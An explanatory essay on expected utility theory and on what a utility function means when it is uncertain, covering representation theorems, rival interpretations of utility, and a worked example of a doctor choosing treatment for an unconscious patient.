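# Interpreting expected utility when the utility function is uncertain or hypothetical

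## What does it mean to maximise expected utility?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Economists use the theory to explain and predict behaviour, and philosophers mostly treat it as a standard of rational choice. Textbook examples supply the utilities, but in practice these are often the least certain part of the problem. It is then unclear what the rule requires, or whether a correct set of utilities exists. The answers depend on what utilities are, and therefore on how the theory derives them.

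### The rule

An outcome is a way that things may turn out, described fully enough to include everything the chooser cares about. An option that leads to each of several outcomes with a definite probability is a gamble (many authors write "lottery"), and a certain outcome counts as a gamble with only one prize. To prefer one option to another is to find it more desirable, or more worth choosing. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. If option $A$ leads to outcome $o_i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected utility is

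$$EU(A)=\sum_i p_i\,u(o_i)$$

where $u(o_i)$ is the utility of that outcome.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it yields an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. Maximising expected utility therefore depends on how far apart the outcomes are in utility, as well as on their order.

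The earliest version of the rule averaged amounts of money, so the spacing between outcomes was already fixed. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces this version to Blaise Pascal's letters to Pierre Fermat about dividing the stakes of an unfinished game. But averaging money can give absurd answers. In the St. Petersburg game, a player wins $1 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 50 cents to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli (1738) proposed averaging the satisfaction that money brings instead. He took satisfaction to grow with the logarithm of a person's total wealth, which gives the game a finite value. But Bernoulli's curve was the same for everybody and covered only money. Both limits disappear if each person has their own utility function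 over outcomes of any kind, but Buchak points out that people may not be able to find their precise utility functions by introspection.

### From preferences to numbers

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to assign utilities without relying on introspection. They asked what conditions a person's preferences among gambles must meet for some utility function to rank the gambles in the same order by expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the method with a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her Bangkok for certain or a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 75%, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then Bangkok's utility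 is 0.75, the expected utility of the gamble. If she had been indifferent at a 10% chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would be 0.1, only slightly above Amsterdam's.

The procedure gives usable numbers only if her answers hang together. The usual modern statement has four axioms:

1. Completeness. Of any two gambles, she prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity. If she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
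3. Continuity. If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. However terrible C is, a small enough chance of it will not put her off.
4. Independence. If she finds A at least as good as B, she also finds a gamble that gives A with some probability, and otherwise C, at least as good as the same gamble with B in A's place. Whatever the two gambles have in common drops out.

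(The wording is later than the theorem. According to the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, a page on a site about the history of economic thought, the 1944 axioms did not include an explicit independence axiom.)

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. A theorem like this, which shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximising some function, is called a representation theorem. The proof generalises the holiday example. We take a good gamble and a bad one as the ends of a scale. For every gamble she ranks between them, there is exactly one probability p at which she is indifferent between that gamble and a chance p of getting the good one and otherwise the bad one.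 We use p as the gamble's utility. Independence lets us replace any gamble in a mixture with its equivalent on this scale. For example, if two gambles have utilities 0.2 and 0.6, she is indifferent between an even chance of each and a 0.4 chance of the good gamble and otherwise the bad one. The utility of a mixture is therefore the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its parts, which is the expected utility formula. The rest of the proof extends the scale beyond its two ends.

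Actual preferences do not always cooperate. The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known failure in 1953, and the Stanford Encyclopedia has a version of it with a hundred numbered tickets. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on the remaining 66. Many people take the certain $2,400, for which the utilities must satisfy

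$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.01\,u(0)+0.33\,u(2500)$$

once the 66 shared tickets cancel. Now let those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option. Many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prizes, which requires the same inequality with its sign reversed. No utility function satisfies both. These people may well have good reasons, and some philosophers blame the axiom and not the people. Either way, anyone who searches such choices for a utility function that all of them maximise will not find one.

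Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but most decisions come without stated odds. A mountaineer considering a summit attempt has weather records at best, and must judge how far they apply to that day. The statistician Leonard Savage (1954) extended the method to such decisions. In his theory, people have preferences among acts, and an act specifies which outcome follows in each possible state of the world. Breaking a sixth egg into an omelette, for instance, yields a bigger omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. Savage derived both a utility function and a probability function from preferences among acts. Preferences can reveal probabilities because someone who would rather bet on a coin landing heads than on tails, for the same prize, thinks heads is more likely, provided that she values the prize equally however the coin lands.

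Savage's axioms build in that proviso and the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence under which a comparison of two acts ignores every state in which they have the same outcome. If her preferences obey the axioms, exactly one probability function fits them, and the utility function is as definite as in the earlier theorem. However, she must have preferences about an enormous number of acts. Thoma explains in *Decision Theory* that these include, for every outcome, an act that produces it in all states. One such act makes the agent very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

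### What the numbers mean

Neither theorem yields a single set of utilities. Take the traveller's utility function $u$, multiply every number by 3 and add 5:

| Option | $u$ | $3u+5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 5 |
| Even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 7.25 |
| 90% chance of Cardiff, otherwise Amsterdam | 0.9 | 7.7 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 8 |

The order is the same in both columns, and it would be the same for any other gambles one cared to add. Because the probabilities of a gamble sum to 1,

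$$\sum_i p_i\,(3u(o_i)+5)=3\sum_i p_i\,u(o_i)+5$$

so every expected utility undergoes the same change as the utilities themselves, and a larger one stays larger. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant is a positive affine transformation. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit is another instance.

Other changes alter the ranking of gambles. Squaring the traveller's utilities keeps Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 but lowers Bangkok to 0.5625. A gamble with a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam would then have a higher expected utility than Bangkok, although she prefers Bangkok.

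Much of what we might read into the numbers therefore depends on the choice of scale. Bangkok has 75% of Cardiff's utility in one column and about 91% in the other, so there is no fact about what fraction of Cardiff's value it has. Thoma points out that the ratios of utility differences are the same for all the permissible functions. The difference in utility between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three-quarters of the difference between Amsterdam and Cardiff on either scale (0.75 out of 1, or 2.25 out of 3), and three-quarters is the probability at which the traveller was indifferent. Someone can be uncertain whether this ratio is 0.75 or 0.4, because the two ratios go with different choices, but not whether Bangkok is "really" worth 0.75 or 7.25, because those values represent the same preferences on different scales.

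The theorems also don't establish how one person's unit of utility compares with another's. Two travellers could rank every gamble the same way even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

### Which comes first

The theorem derives utilities from preferences, whereas in everyday explanations people choose things because they value them. Cardiff gets the higher utility of 1 because the traveller prefers it, not the other way round. According to the HET Website, Bernoulli held that people draw satisfaction from outcomes and value gambles accordingly, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern treated preferences over gambles as logically prior even to preferences over outcomes.

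This makes an unknown utility function puzzling. If the function summarises someone's preferences among gambles, then a person who has a full set of preferences, and knows them, has nothing further to discover. A person whose preferences have gaps is not obviously ignorant of anything either. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether everyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers hold that rationality requires only that such gaps could be filled without violating the other axioms. There are usually several ways to fill them, each giving a different utility function, and the theorem does not identify any of these as the function the person had all along. Whether utilities are ever more than a summary of preferences is disputed.

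Buchak distinguishes two readings of the rule. On the first, a person's preferences must maximise the expectation of some utility function or other. She can meet this requirement by obeying the axioms, even if she never knows what the function is. On the second, she has a particular utility function and must maximise its expectation. If her utilities are something apart from her preferences, then not knowing them can lead her to maximise the wrong function, even when her preferences obey the axioms. People usually have the second reading in mind when they worry about getting the utilities wrong, but the theorems do less to explain it than the first.

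### Who is uncertain, and about whom

A person choosing for herself may be uncertain about her own utilities. Thoma considers giving up life at home for a year on a boat that has an even chance of being seaworthy. The utilities are 200 for a good year afloat, 20 for a year with storm damage and 100 for staying at home, so the boat has an expected utility of 110 and is the better choice. But somebody who has never lived on a boat has little basis for the figure of 200, and if it were 150, the boat's expected utility would drop to 85. She could follow von Neumann and Morgenstern and ask herself which gambles she would accept, but her answers would rest on the same inexperience.

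A helper, such as a guardian or a doctor, is uncertain about someone else's preferences. That person may have definite preferences that the helper cannot consult, and it is then natural to speak of a true utility function that the helper has yet to learn. This is less natural when the person has never thought about the decision, because the preferences the helper is looking for may not exist yet.

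An analyst can use a utility function to explain or predict people's choices without choosing for anyone. Economists posit utility functions to explain the demand for insurance, and since Frank Ramsey's work in 1926 philosophers have used expected utility theory to infer people's beliefs and desires from their choices. An analyst's function fails if it predicts the wrong choices. It is harder to say whether a function could predict every choice correctly and still be false. That question matters more to someone helping a person than to an economist forecasting premiums, because two functions that fit everything the person has done so far may recommend different treatment in a new situation.

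### A doctor and an unconscious patient

A doctor must choose a treatment for a patient who is unconscious and has left no instructions. Surgery gives a 70% chance of full recovery and a 30% chance of death. Medication is certain to give partial recovery. The doctor is confident of these medical facts but unsure how much the patient would value partial recovery.

Let death have a utility of 0 and full recovery a utility of 1. The doctor has two hypotheses about the patient, and each implies a candidate utility function. The first assigns partial recovery a utility of 0.9, so the patient would choose surgery over medication only if the chance of full recovery were above 90%. On the second, partial recovery has a utility of 0.4, so the patient would choose surgery if that chance were above 40%. Both hypotheses rank the three outcomes in the same order.

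Surgery has the same expected utility under both hypotheses, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, because partial recovery is not one of its possible results. Medication has an expected utility of 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.4 under the second, so it is better than surgery if the first is right and worse if the second is.

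## What would make a statement about someone's utilities true?

The doctor's first hypothesis was that partial recovery is worth 0.9 to the patient, meaning that the difference in utility between death and partial recovery is nine-tenths of the difference between death and full recovery. For the doctor to be uncertain about this ratio, something must make a hypothesis about it true or false. Philosophers and economists disagree about what that is, and for some patients their accounts give different ratios.

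Suppose that this patient, if he were awake, would sign the consent form for surgery only if the chance of full recovery were above 90%, because he recoils at the word "death" on the form. When he thinks calmly about everything he cares about, he judges surgery better at any chance above 40%. If he had also spent time with people who live with partial recovery, he would put the threshold at 80%. His conduct suggests a utility of 0.9 for partial recovery, his calm judgement 0.4 and his better-informed judgement 0.8. The doctor's two hypotheses could then both be true, because they could be about different things. How good partial recovery would be for him is a further question, which his judgements may not settle.

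### Utilities as a record of choices

On the strictest reading, a person's utilities describe only what he would choose. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this reading in 2008 against behavioural economists, who wanted economic models to include more psychology. According to Moscati's *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (2021), they held that preferring one thing to another just means that you would choose it if given the chance, and that "utility maximisation" is a synonym for "choice". The statement about partial recovery is then true if the patient would choose surgery whenever the chance of full recovery was above 90% and medication whenever it was below, and if his other choices fit the same utility function. The doctor is uncertain about what the patient would choose, which is an ordinary question of fact, although nobody can check the answer while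 the patient is unconscious.

This is a form of constructivism about utility, the view that utilities only describe a pattern in someone's preferences or choices. Realism about utility is the view that utilities measure something that exists apart from those preferences or choices and helps to explain them.

The main attraction of the choice reading is that it needs no theory of why people choose as they do. People act from habit, impulse, obligation and long deliberation, and psychologists agree that how people choose varies with circumstances. Researchers have even fitted decision theory to the behaviour of rats and pigeons. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that an analyst can describe all these choosers with the same mathematics, so long as they choose consistently. A reading that required a particular kind of mental state would exclude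 some of them.

Most philosophers reply that the choice reading leaves decision theory unable to explain actions. We ordinarily explain an action by citing a belief and a desire that caused it and were the agent's reasons for it. For example, someone drinks from a mug because she wants coffee and believes that the mug contains some. Decision theory can give explanations of this kind if utilities and probabilities are precise versions of desires and beliefs, but apparently not if they only redescribe choices. Thoma denies that the mental reading has this advantage. The everyday explanation cites a desire for something general, such as drinking some coffee. Outcomes in decision theory must include everything the agent cares about, so her preferences are about things like drinking coffee in the morning, when she is not running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. People can act intentionally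 and for good reasons without having any attitude to such a detailed situation, and the better explanation of what they do usually cites their more general desires. Thoma concludes that we should read preferences as summaries of choice, and then use the patterns in them to work out what people want.

The patient's partial recovery, fully described, might include a slight limp, a return to work after a year and a daughter who visits on Sundays. He may never have formed an attitude to that whole outcome. But he may badly want to work again, and that desire and others could explain a consistent pattern of choices that the figure 0.9 describes.

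Thoma concedes that the analyst must describe the options as the chooser understands them. If the patient refused the medication because he thought it was poison, his refusal would not show how much he values partial recovery. The most common objection to the choice reading starts from cases like this. A choice results from both beliefs and preferences, so different combinations can produce the same choice. If the patient turns down surgery, he may value partial recovery at 0.9, or he may value it at 0.4 and put his chance of surviving the operation at 30%, whatever the surgeon tells him. Moscati attributes this objection to Daniel Hausman, Richard Bradley and Francesco Guala, among others. Ran Spiegler and Andrew Caplin point out that economists' own models contain preferences about situations that nobody can choose. A player in a game, for example, has preferences about results that depend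 on what the other players do. John Beshears and colleagues add that some choices are mistakes caused by inattention or inexperience.

The patient who recoils from the consent form seems to be making a mistake of this sort. But if his utilities just record his choices, partial recovery is worth 0.9 to him and he has made no mistake. A defender could answer that the relevant choices are those he would make when calm. However, each condition that screens out mistakes relies a little more on an idea of what he really wants, which the choice reading was meant to avoid. The economist Don Ross defends Gul and Pesendorfer on the different ground that economics studies aggregate supply and demand, where individual quirks hardly matter. Moscati thinks this misdescribes economics. Even if Ross is right, his defence does not help the doctor, who is concerned with a single patient's utilities.

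### Utilities as states of mind

Hausman (2012) takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation. As Thoma describes his view, someone prefers A to B if they judge A to be better, taking into account everything relevant. The patient's calm judgement about surgery is an evaluation of this kind, so on this view partial recovery is worth 0.4 to him, whatever he would sign.

Even if preferences are mental states, utilities may still be only a summary of them. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, adopts Buchak's contrast between formalism and psychological realism. A formalist thinks the psychological facts are how the patient ranks his options, including gambles, and that his utility function just redescribes this ranking. A realist thinks that how strongly he prefers one thing to another is a separate psychological fact, and that his rankings are evidence of it.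 The difference matters when his preferences have gaps, as everybody's do. A formalist must then conclude that he has no unique utility function, but a realist can hold that partial recovery is worth exactly 0.9 to him even though nobody could derive that number from his preferences.

One reason to think that people have utilities in their minds comes from Dietrich and List (2016), who defend a version of functionalism on which preferences are mental states because they play the role of desires in explaining what people do. They observe that economists at least treat people as if they had beliefs and preferences, and predict their behaviour by assuming that they are rational. If our best theories of choice are committed to preferences, they argue, we should accept that preferences exist.

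Moscati objects that this makes things real by decree, and that there is more than one candidate for the best theory. Herbert Simon, and later Gerd Gigerenzer, modelled people as following simple rules, and their models contain no preferences. The patient's rule, for example, might be never to accept a treatment that could kill him, although he wants the fullest recovery he can get. He would then refuse surgery however small the risk. For a utility function to fit him, the utility of medication would have to be above every chance $p$ of full recovery below 1, so it would have to be at least 1. But he prefers full recovery to partial recovery, so it would also have to be less than 1. No utility function fits him, although his conduct is easy to predict.

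Other critics accept that preferences are real but doubt that Hausman has found the right mental state. Erik Angner sees little sign that economists have such a demanding evaluation in mind, and thinks they are closer to treating preferences as simple desires. Guala proposes that to prefer something is to be disposed, given one's beliefs, to choose it in certain circumstances. The mechanism behind this disposition is mainly psychological in humans, but it is different in a committee, a jellyfish or a robot. This proposal keeps much of the generality that Thoma wants while still allowing that something in the patient makes him choose as he does. It doesn't specify how the mechanism works, so it leaves open whether any part of it corresponds to the 0.9.

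### What the patient would prefer if he knew more

The patient's calm judgement may rest on ignorance, since he has never lived with partial recovery and may imagine it as worse than it is. We could identify his utilities with the preferences he would have if he knew the relevant facts and had reflected on them, which in his case gives 0.8. On this reading, unlike the mental one, a person can be mistaken about his utilities even after evaluating his options sincerely and carefully, because his information was bad. The doctor is then uncertain about what the patient would think in conditions that have never held.

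There may not be a single answer. The patient could learn about partial recovery from statistics, from a week on a rehabilitation ward or from a year of living with it, and he might arrive at a different threshold each time. A year's experience could also change what he cares about, and it is unclear why the preferences he would then have should govern his treatment now. Anyone who defends this reading has to pick which conditions count. If they pick the conditions in which he would judge well, the reading already depends on some idea of what is good for him.

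### How good the outcome is

Utilities could also measure goodness instead of preference. The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), applied the axioms of expected utility theory to the relation "at least as good as". A utility of 0.9 then means that partial recovery is exactly as good for the patient as a 90% chance of full recovery with a 10% chance of death. Wedgwood holds that rational choices maximise the expectation of a kind of objective goodness. He uses the word "utility" only for a measure of preference, so he describes his view as rejecting the claim that rational choices maximise utility.

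Wedgwood begins with an easy way to make preferences obey the axioms, which is to say that someone "prefers" A to B whenever she expects more money from A. These preferences are always transitive and independent, because expected sums of money are. But it would be foolish to choose by them. She would pay any price for the St. Petersburg game, and she would never buy insurance for more than its expected payout. Utility would also be redundant, since money already measures these preferences. So expected utility theorists need a more ordinary notion of preference. Wedgwood argues that preferences in the ordinary sense do not obey enough of the axioms for a utility function to measure them, even in an ideally rational person. He allows that preferences can be understood in another way that does make them obey the axioms, but thinks that anyone who adopts it has in effect accepted that rational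 choice aims at goodness.

On this account, the doctor could know all about the patient's choices and thoughts and still not know whether 0.9 is right, because the uncertainty is about value. The patient could be wrong about it too. This fits how people deliberate, since they often ask what would be best instead of treating their present inclinations as the answer. But it is hard to see how to measure goodness, because no observation like the traveller's indifference shows that a gamble and a certain outcome are equally good. A doctor who acted on a figure for goodness, against what the patient himself would prefer with full information, would also need to justify overriding him.

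### The same preferences with other numbers

Realists about utilities or degrees of belief must also decide which of their numerical properties are real. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, raised this problem for beliefs. The preferences that let us describe someone's degrees of belief as probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, provided that she combines them with her utilities by a different rule. Her preferences therefore do not show that her degrees of belief are probabilities unless we assume that she maximises expected utility.

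Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, works through several alternatives, including Zynda's own. Replace every probability $p$ with the number $c=9p+1$. The 70% chance of recovery after surgery becomes 7.3, the 30% chance of death becomes 3.7, and certainty becomes 10. The two chances now add up to 11, more than the figure for certainty, so these numbers are not probabilities in different units. They give the wrong results in the expected utility formula, but another rule works. For each possible outcome, multiply the utility by $c$ and subtract the utility once, then add up the results:

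$$\sum_i (c_i u_i-u_i)=\sum_i \big((9p_i+1)u_i-u_i\big)=9\sum_i p_i u_i$$

If partial recovery has utility 0.9, surgery scores (7.3 × 1 − 1) + (3.7 × 0 − 0) = 6.3, and medication scores 10 × 0.9 − 0.9 = 8.1. Each score is nine times the expected utility, so the options keep their order. No choice by the patient could therefore reveal whether he has probabilities and uses them to average utilities, or has the other numbers and uses the other rule.

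Elliott describes three kinds of realism about degrees of belief and contrasts them with constructivism. Each view in the table accepts all the representations in the rows above it and adds more.

| View | What it accepts as another description of the same thing |
|---|---|
| Numerical realism | Only the ordinary probabilities |
| Scalar realism | Also $10p$, with the ordinary rule |
| Structural realism | Also $9p+1$ and $10^p$, each with its own rule |
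| Constructivism | Also versions that add an attitude to risk, or let the utility of an outcome vary with the state of the world |

A numerical realist thinks that at most one set of numbers correctly describes a person's degrees of belief. For a scalar realist, multiplying them all by 10 is like converting lengths from one unit to another. Elliott, who defends structural realism, also compares beliefs with lengths. We normally assign numbers to lengths so that the number for two rods laid end to end is the sum of their separate numbers. We could instead assign each rod 10 to the power of its length in metres, and multiply. We would have to rewrite every law that involves length, such as Hooke's law for springs, but the rewritten law would describe the same springs. Elliott likewise regards $9p+1$ and its rule as the ordinary theory in another notation.

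Elliott does not extend this to every representation that yields the same preferences. Suppose the patient's confidence in any event is the square root of the probability that the doctor would give it, so that he is about 84% confident of surviving surgery. He is also cautious, and squares his confidence before using it to weight outcomes. He will choose exactly like a man who is 70% confident and has no special attitude to risk. A constructivist would call these two descriptions of one pattern of preferences, while a structural realist would say they describe different minds. Elliott's test is whether we can translate beliefs and utilities separately into the other theory, number by number, so that they remain independent of each other and together determine the same preferences. The version with $9p+1$ passes this test, but the version with caution fails because it splits a single quantity,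 confidence, into two.

Not everything in Elliott's account of degrees of belief carries over to utilities. Hardly anyone is a numerical realist about utilities, since multiplying them all by 3 and adding 5 changes nothing that matters. But we can change the notation for utilities too. Squaring the traveller's utilities misrepresented her preferences only because we still averaged them in the usual way. If we square the patient's utilities, which makes partial recovery 0.81, and then take square roots before averaging, his preferences stay the same. So the ratio of 0.9 is a fact about the patient only given our practice of averaging utilities without transforming them first. He is indifferent between partial recovery and a gamble with a 90% chance of full recovery and a 10% chance of death, whichever notation we use.

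Zynda treated as real only what all the alternative representations have in common, and concluded that degrees of belief are purely a matter of order. The same approach would be drastic for utilities. The doctor's two hypotheses put the three outcomes in the same order, so they could differ only in how the patient combines utilities with probabilities. Elliott rejects the approach even for beliefs. Addition is meaningful for lengths in metres even though the two ways of numbering lengths do not share it.

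### From preferences to minds

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems do not justify a realist's hope that someone's preferences reveal her utilities. A theorem shows that we can represent a person with suitable preferences as an expected utility maximiser, but a representation can be inaccurate, as when we represent a cash machine as a human bank teller. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes is initially an expected utility maximiser. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain act would endanger her, yet he prefers the act that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him the utilities he had before the blow, which no longer match his desires.

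Meacham and Weisberg argue that anyone who objects that no mind could be like this has added an assumption to the theorem and must defend it. If the assumption is the empirical claim that people's actual utilities match the ones a theorem would assign, they think the evidence is against it. People act against what they know to be their own interest. Beliefs and desires also interact with much besides preference, such as anger and fear. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room rather than brush one off her desk. If the assumption is not empirical, they consider the resulting view uninteresting. We can define "utility" as whatever number the theorem assigns, but then the patient's utilities need not have anything to do with what he wants. They prefer to treat utilities as a theoretical notion that grew out of everyday talk about desire, and to leave psychologists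 to establish whether it is viable.

Their argument is convincing against anyone who wants to deduce desires from preferences alone, but it hardly affects Gul and Pesendorfer's position, because they did not claim to describe minds.

David Lewis and Donald Davidson wanted to infer people's mental states from their behaviour, and they openly accepted the extra assumption. They imagined a radical interpreter, who tries to discover what a person believes, wants and means. *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, by Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, examines a version in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about a woman called Karla but nothing about her thoughts or language. Lewis held that decision theory systematises the platitudes that give words like "belief" and "desire" their meaning. If having certain desires just is being representable in the way the theory describes, then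 an interpreter who knows Karla's preferences and applies a representation theorem cannot get her desires wrong, and a case like Holmes after the blow is impossible.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that this plan fails with any existing decision theory. Either more than one interpretation of Karla fits the facts, or the theory does not apply to ordinary people, or the interpreter needs information that he cannot have. Zynda's alternatives suggest how several interpretations could fit the same facts. Ordinary people's preferences are not nearly complete enough for the theorems. Davidson himself ruled out Frank Ramsey's method of measuring beliefs and desires because it requires information the interpreter cannot have. The experimenter has to describe gambles to Karla, so he must already understand her language.

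Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume throughout that there is a fact about what Karla wants. If their argument is right, an interpreter could not work out such facts from physical facts using existing decision theory. The doctor is in a better position than the interpreter, because the patient's family speak the doctor's language and can report what the patient used to say about illness, and the doctor has a fair idea of what people generally want. But no representation theorem supplies this additional evidence.

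### Explaining choices and giving advice

The right reading of utilities may depend on what we use decision theory for. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mental reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behavioural one, on which they merely represent preferences. He argues that the mental reading is better for describing people, but that we need the behavioural reading when we use the theory to say how people ought to choose. An obvious reason to favour the mental reading for description is that utilities cannot explain someone's preferences if they only restate them. Thoma would answer that coarser desires explain the preferences, and that decision theory can at most help us find those desires.

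The claim about advice is more surprising, but there is a strong argument for it. Suppose that strength of preference is a real quantity, and that partial recovery is really worth 0.9 to the patient, but he chooses as if it were worth 0.81. He accepts surgery with an 85% chance of full recovery, although the average of his real utilities is 0.85 for surgery and 0.9 for medication. His preferences obey all the axioms, because they maximise expected utility for a function that assigns 0.81 to partial recovery. The standard argument for the rule is that rational preferences obey the axioms. That argument supports the rule only on the behavioural reading, and by that argument he has done nothing wrong. We need another argument to conclude that he should maximise the expectation of his real utilities.

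The rule may have a defence that does not rely on the theorems. Meacham and Weisberg agree that the theorems do not justify it, but they would defend it as we defend moral principles, by weighing its advantages and drawbacks and comparing its results with our judgements about cases. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, likewise distinguishes justifying claims about rational belief and desire from measuring beliefs and desires. If such a defence succeeds, an adviser can use the mental reading, so Okasha's claim is only as well supported as the argument that no such defence works.

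The behavioural reading also provides little guidance. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality* recounts the complaint that utilities understood this way help a person make his preferences consistent but cannot restrict what he chooses in a new situation. The patient has never had to weigh partial recovery against a risk of death. Whichever treatment he chose, some utility function would fit both that choice and his earlier ones, so the rule would not favour either treatment. The behavioural reading is enough for checking whether someone's choices are consistent, but it helps the doctor only if the patient already has a preference between the treatments or his other preferences imply one.

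### Can people be unsure of their own utilities?

So far only the doctor has been uncertain, but Schulz (2020), in *Uncertain preferences in rational decision*, argues that people can also be rationally uncertain about their own preferences. The argument relies on gradual change, an idea Schulz took from Timothy Williamson's work on what people can know about their own condition. Someone who strongly prefers living in a city might come, over ten years, to prefer the country just as strongly, with each day's change too small to notice. On the first day she can be certain that she prefers the city, and on the last that she prefers the country. If she were certain of her preference throughout, her certainty would have to switch from the city to the country between one day and the next, although she could detect no difference between the two days. It is more plausible that she is rationally uncertain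 for part of the ten years. Williamson's argument leads to the stronger conclusion that at some point she does not know which she prefers, but Schulz needs only the uncertainty.

The obvious objection is that if the woman prefers the city, she has only to consider the matter to be sure that she does. One version, which Schulz takes from Keith DeRose, is that a concept may be transparent in its central applications but not at its margins. That version allows the woman to be uncertain, because her case is at the margin. Selim Berker has suggested that purely phenomenal conditions, possibly including feeling cold, escape Williamson's argument. Schulz notes that even Berker seems to leave room for uncertainty about them, and a preference does not look much like a sensation anyway. If preferring something consists in what one would choose, people can be uncertain about their preferences because,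 as Schulz points out, they can be uncertain about how they would choose. If it is a judgement about which option is better, as Hausman thinks, they can hesitate over it as they do over other judgements.

A view that Schulz associates with the philosopher Charles Taylor, that how people interpret their own desires partly determines what those desires are, is harder to answer. If it is right, the woman who wonders whether she wants to leave the city might be making up her mind, and until she did, she would have no preference to be uncertain about. A constructivist could similarly say that no utility function fits her choices in her middle years, because they waver.

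Gradual change also doesn't account for uncertainty as large as that in the doctor's example. The woman is uncertain when the city and the country are almost equally attractive to her, so she loses little if she guesses wrong. The doctor's candidate values for partial recovery are 0.9 and 0.4, and acting on the wrong one could leave the patient much worse off. Large uncertainty about one's own utilities must have another source, most likely inexperience. Schulz discusses Katherine, who is unsure whether she wants another child but thinks it more likely that she does. The two options need not be nearly equal for her. Schulz has to assume that she has no reason to expect a wish for another child to be weak and a wish against it to be strong, because otherwise acting on the more likely preference might be too risky.

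What Katherine does not know depends on what utilities are. If they record choices, she is trying to predict her own decision, which is odd when she has yet to make it. If they measure a state of mind, she is trying to discover what she already wants. She could know her present wishes perfectly and still wonder what she would prefer after more experience, or whether another child would make her life better. Schulz argues that uncertainty about preferences should play the same part in a rational decision as uncertainty about facts about the world, such as whether Katherine can conceive.

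## Is uncertainty about utility different from uncertainty about the world?

If Schulz is right, the doctor can treat the patient's values as one more unknown fact, like his chance of surviving surgery. We handle unknown facts by averaging over the possibilities, and we can do the same with candidate utility functions. Let $q_j$ be the probability that candidate $u_j$ is the right one. The expected expected utility of option $A$ is

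$$EEU(A)=\sum_j q_j\sum_i p_i\,u_j(o_i)$$

The inner sum is the option's ordinary expected utility under one candidate utility function, and the outer sum averages these expected utilities over the candidates. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier discusses the formula for programs that must choose for a user, or predict what the user will do, without knowing the user's exact utilities. Game theorists use the same idea when players do not know what their opponents want.

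Suppose the doctor thinks the two hypotheses about the patient are equally likely. Medication then scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. Surgery scores 0.7, its value under both hypotheses, so the doctor should operate. The calculation makes sense only if the two candidate utility functions share a scale, which we imposed by giving death 0 and full recovery 1 in both.

### One choice, with nothing to learn

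A doctor who had no doubts about the patient's values could have reached the same decision. We can add up the terms of the formula in either order:

$$\sum_j q_j\sum_i p_i\,u_j(o_i)=\sum_i p_i\Big(\sum_j q_j\,u_j(o_i)\Big)=\sum_i p_i\,\bar u(o_i)$$

Here $\bar u$, the weighted sum of the candidates, is itself a utility function. It assigns 0 to death, 0.65 to partial recovery and 1 to full recovery. A colleague who was certain that $\bar u$ was the patient's utility function would rank all the treatments the same way as the uncertain doctor, whatever the medical odds.

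The option with the highest average expected utility may not be the best under any candidate utility function. Suppose a milder operation gives a 50% chance of full recovery, a 40% chance of partial recovery and a 10% chance of death. Under the first hypothesis its expected utility is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86, less than the 0.9 for medication. Under the second it is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.66, less than the 0.7 for surgery. But its average across the two hypotheses is 0.76, higher than that of medication or surgery. A doctor who considered only the treatments that are best under one of the hypotheses would miss it.

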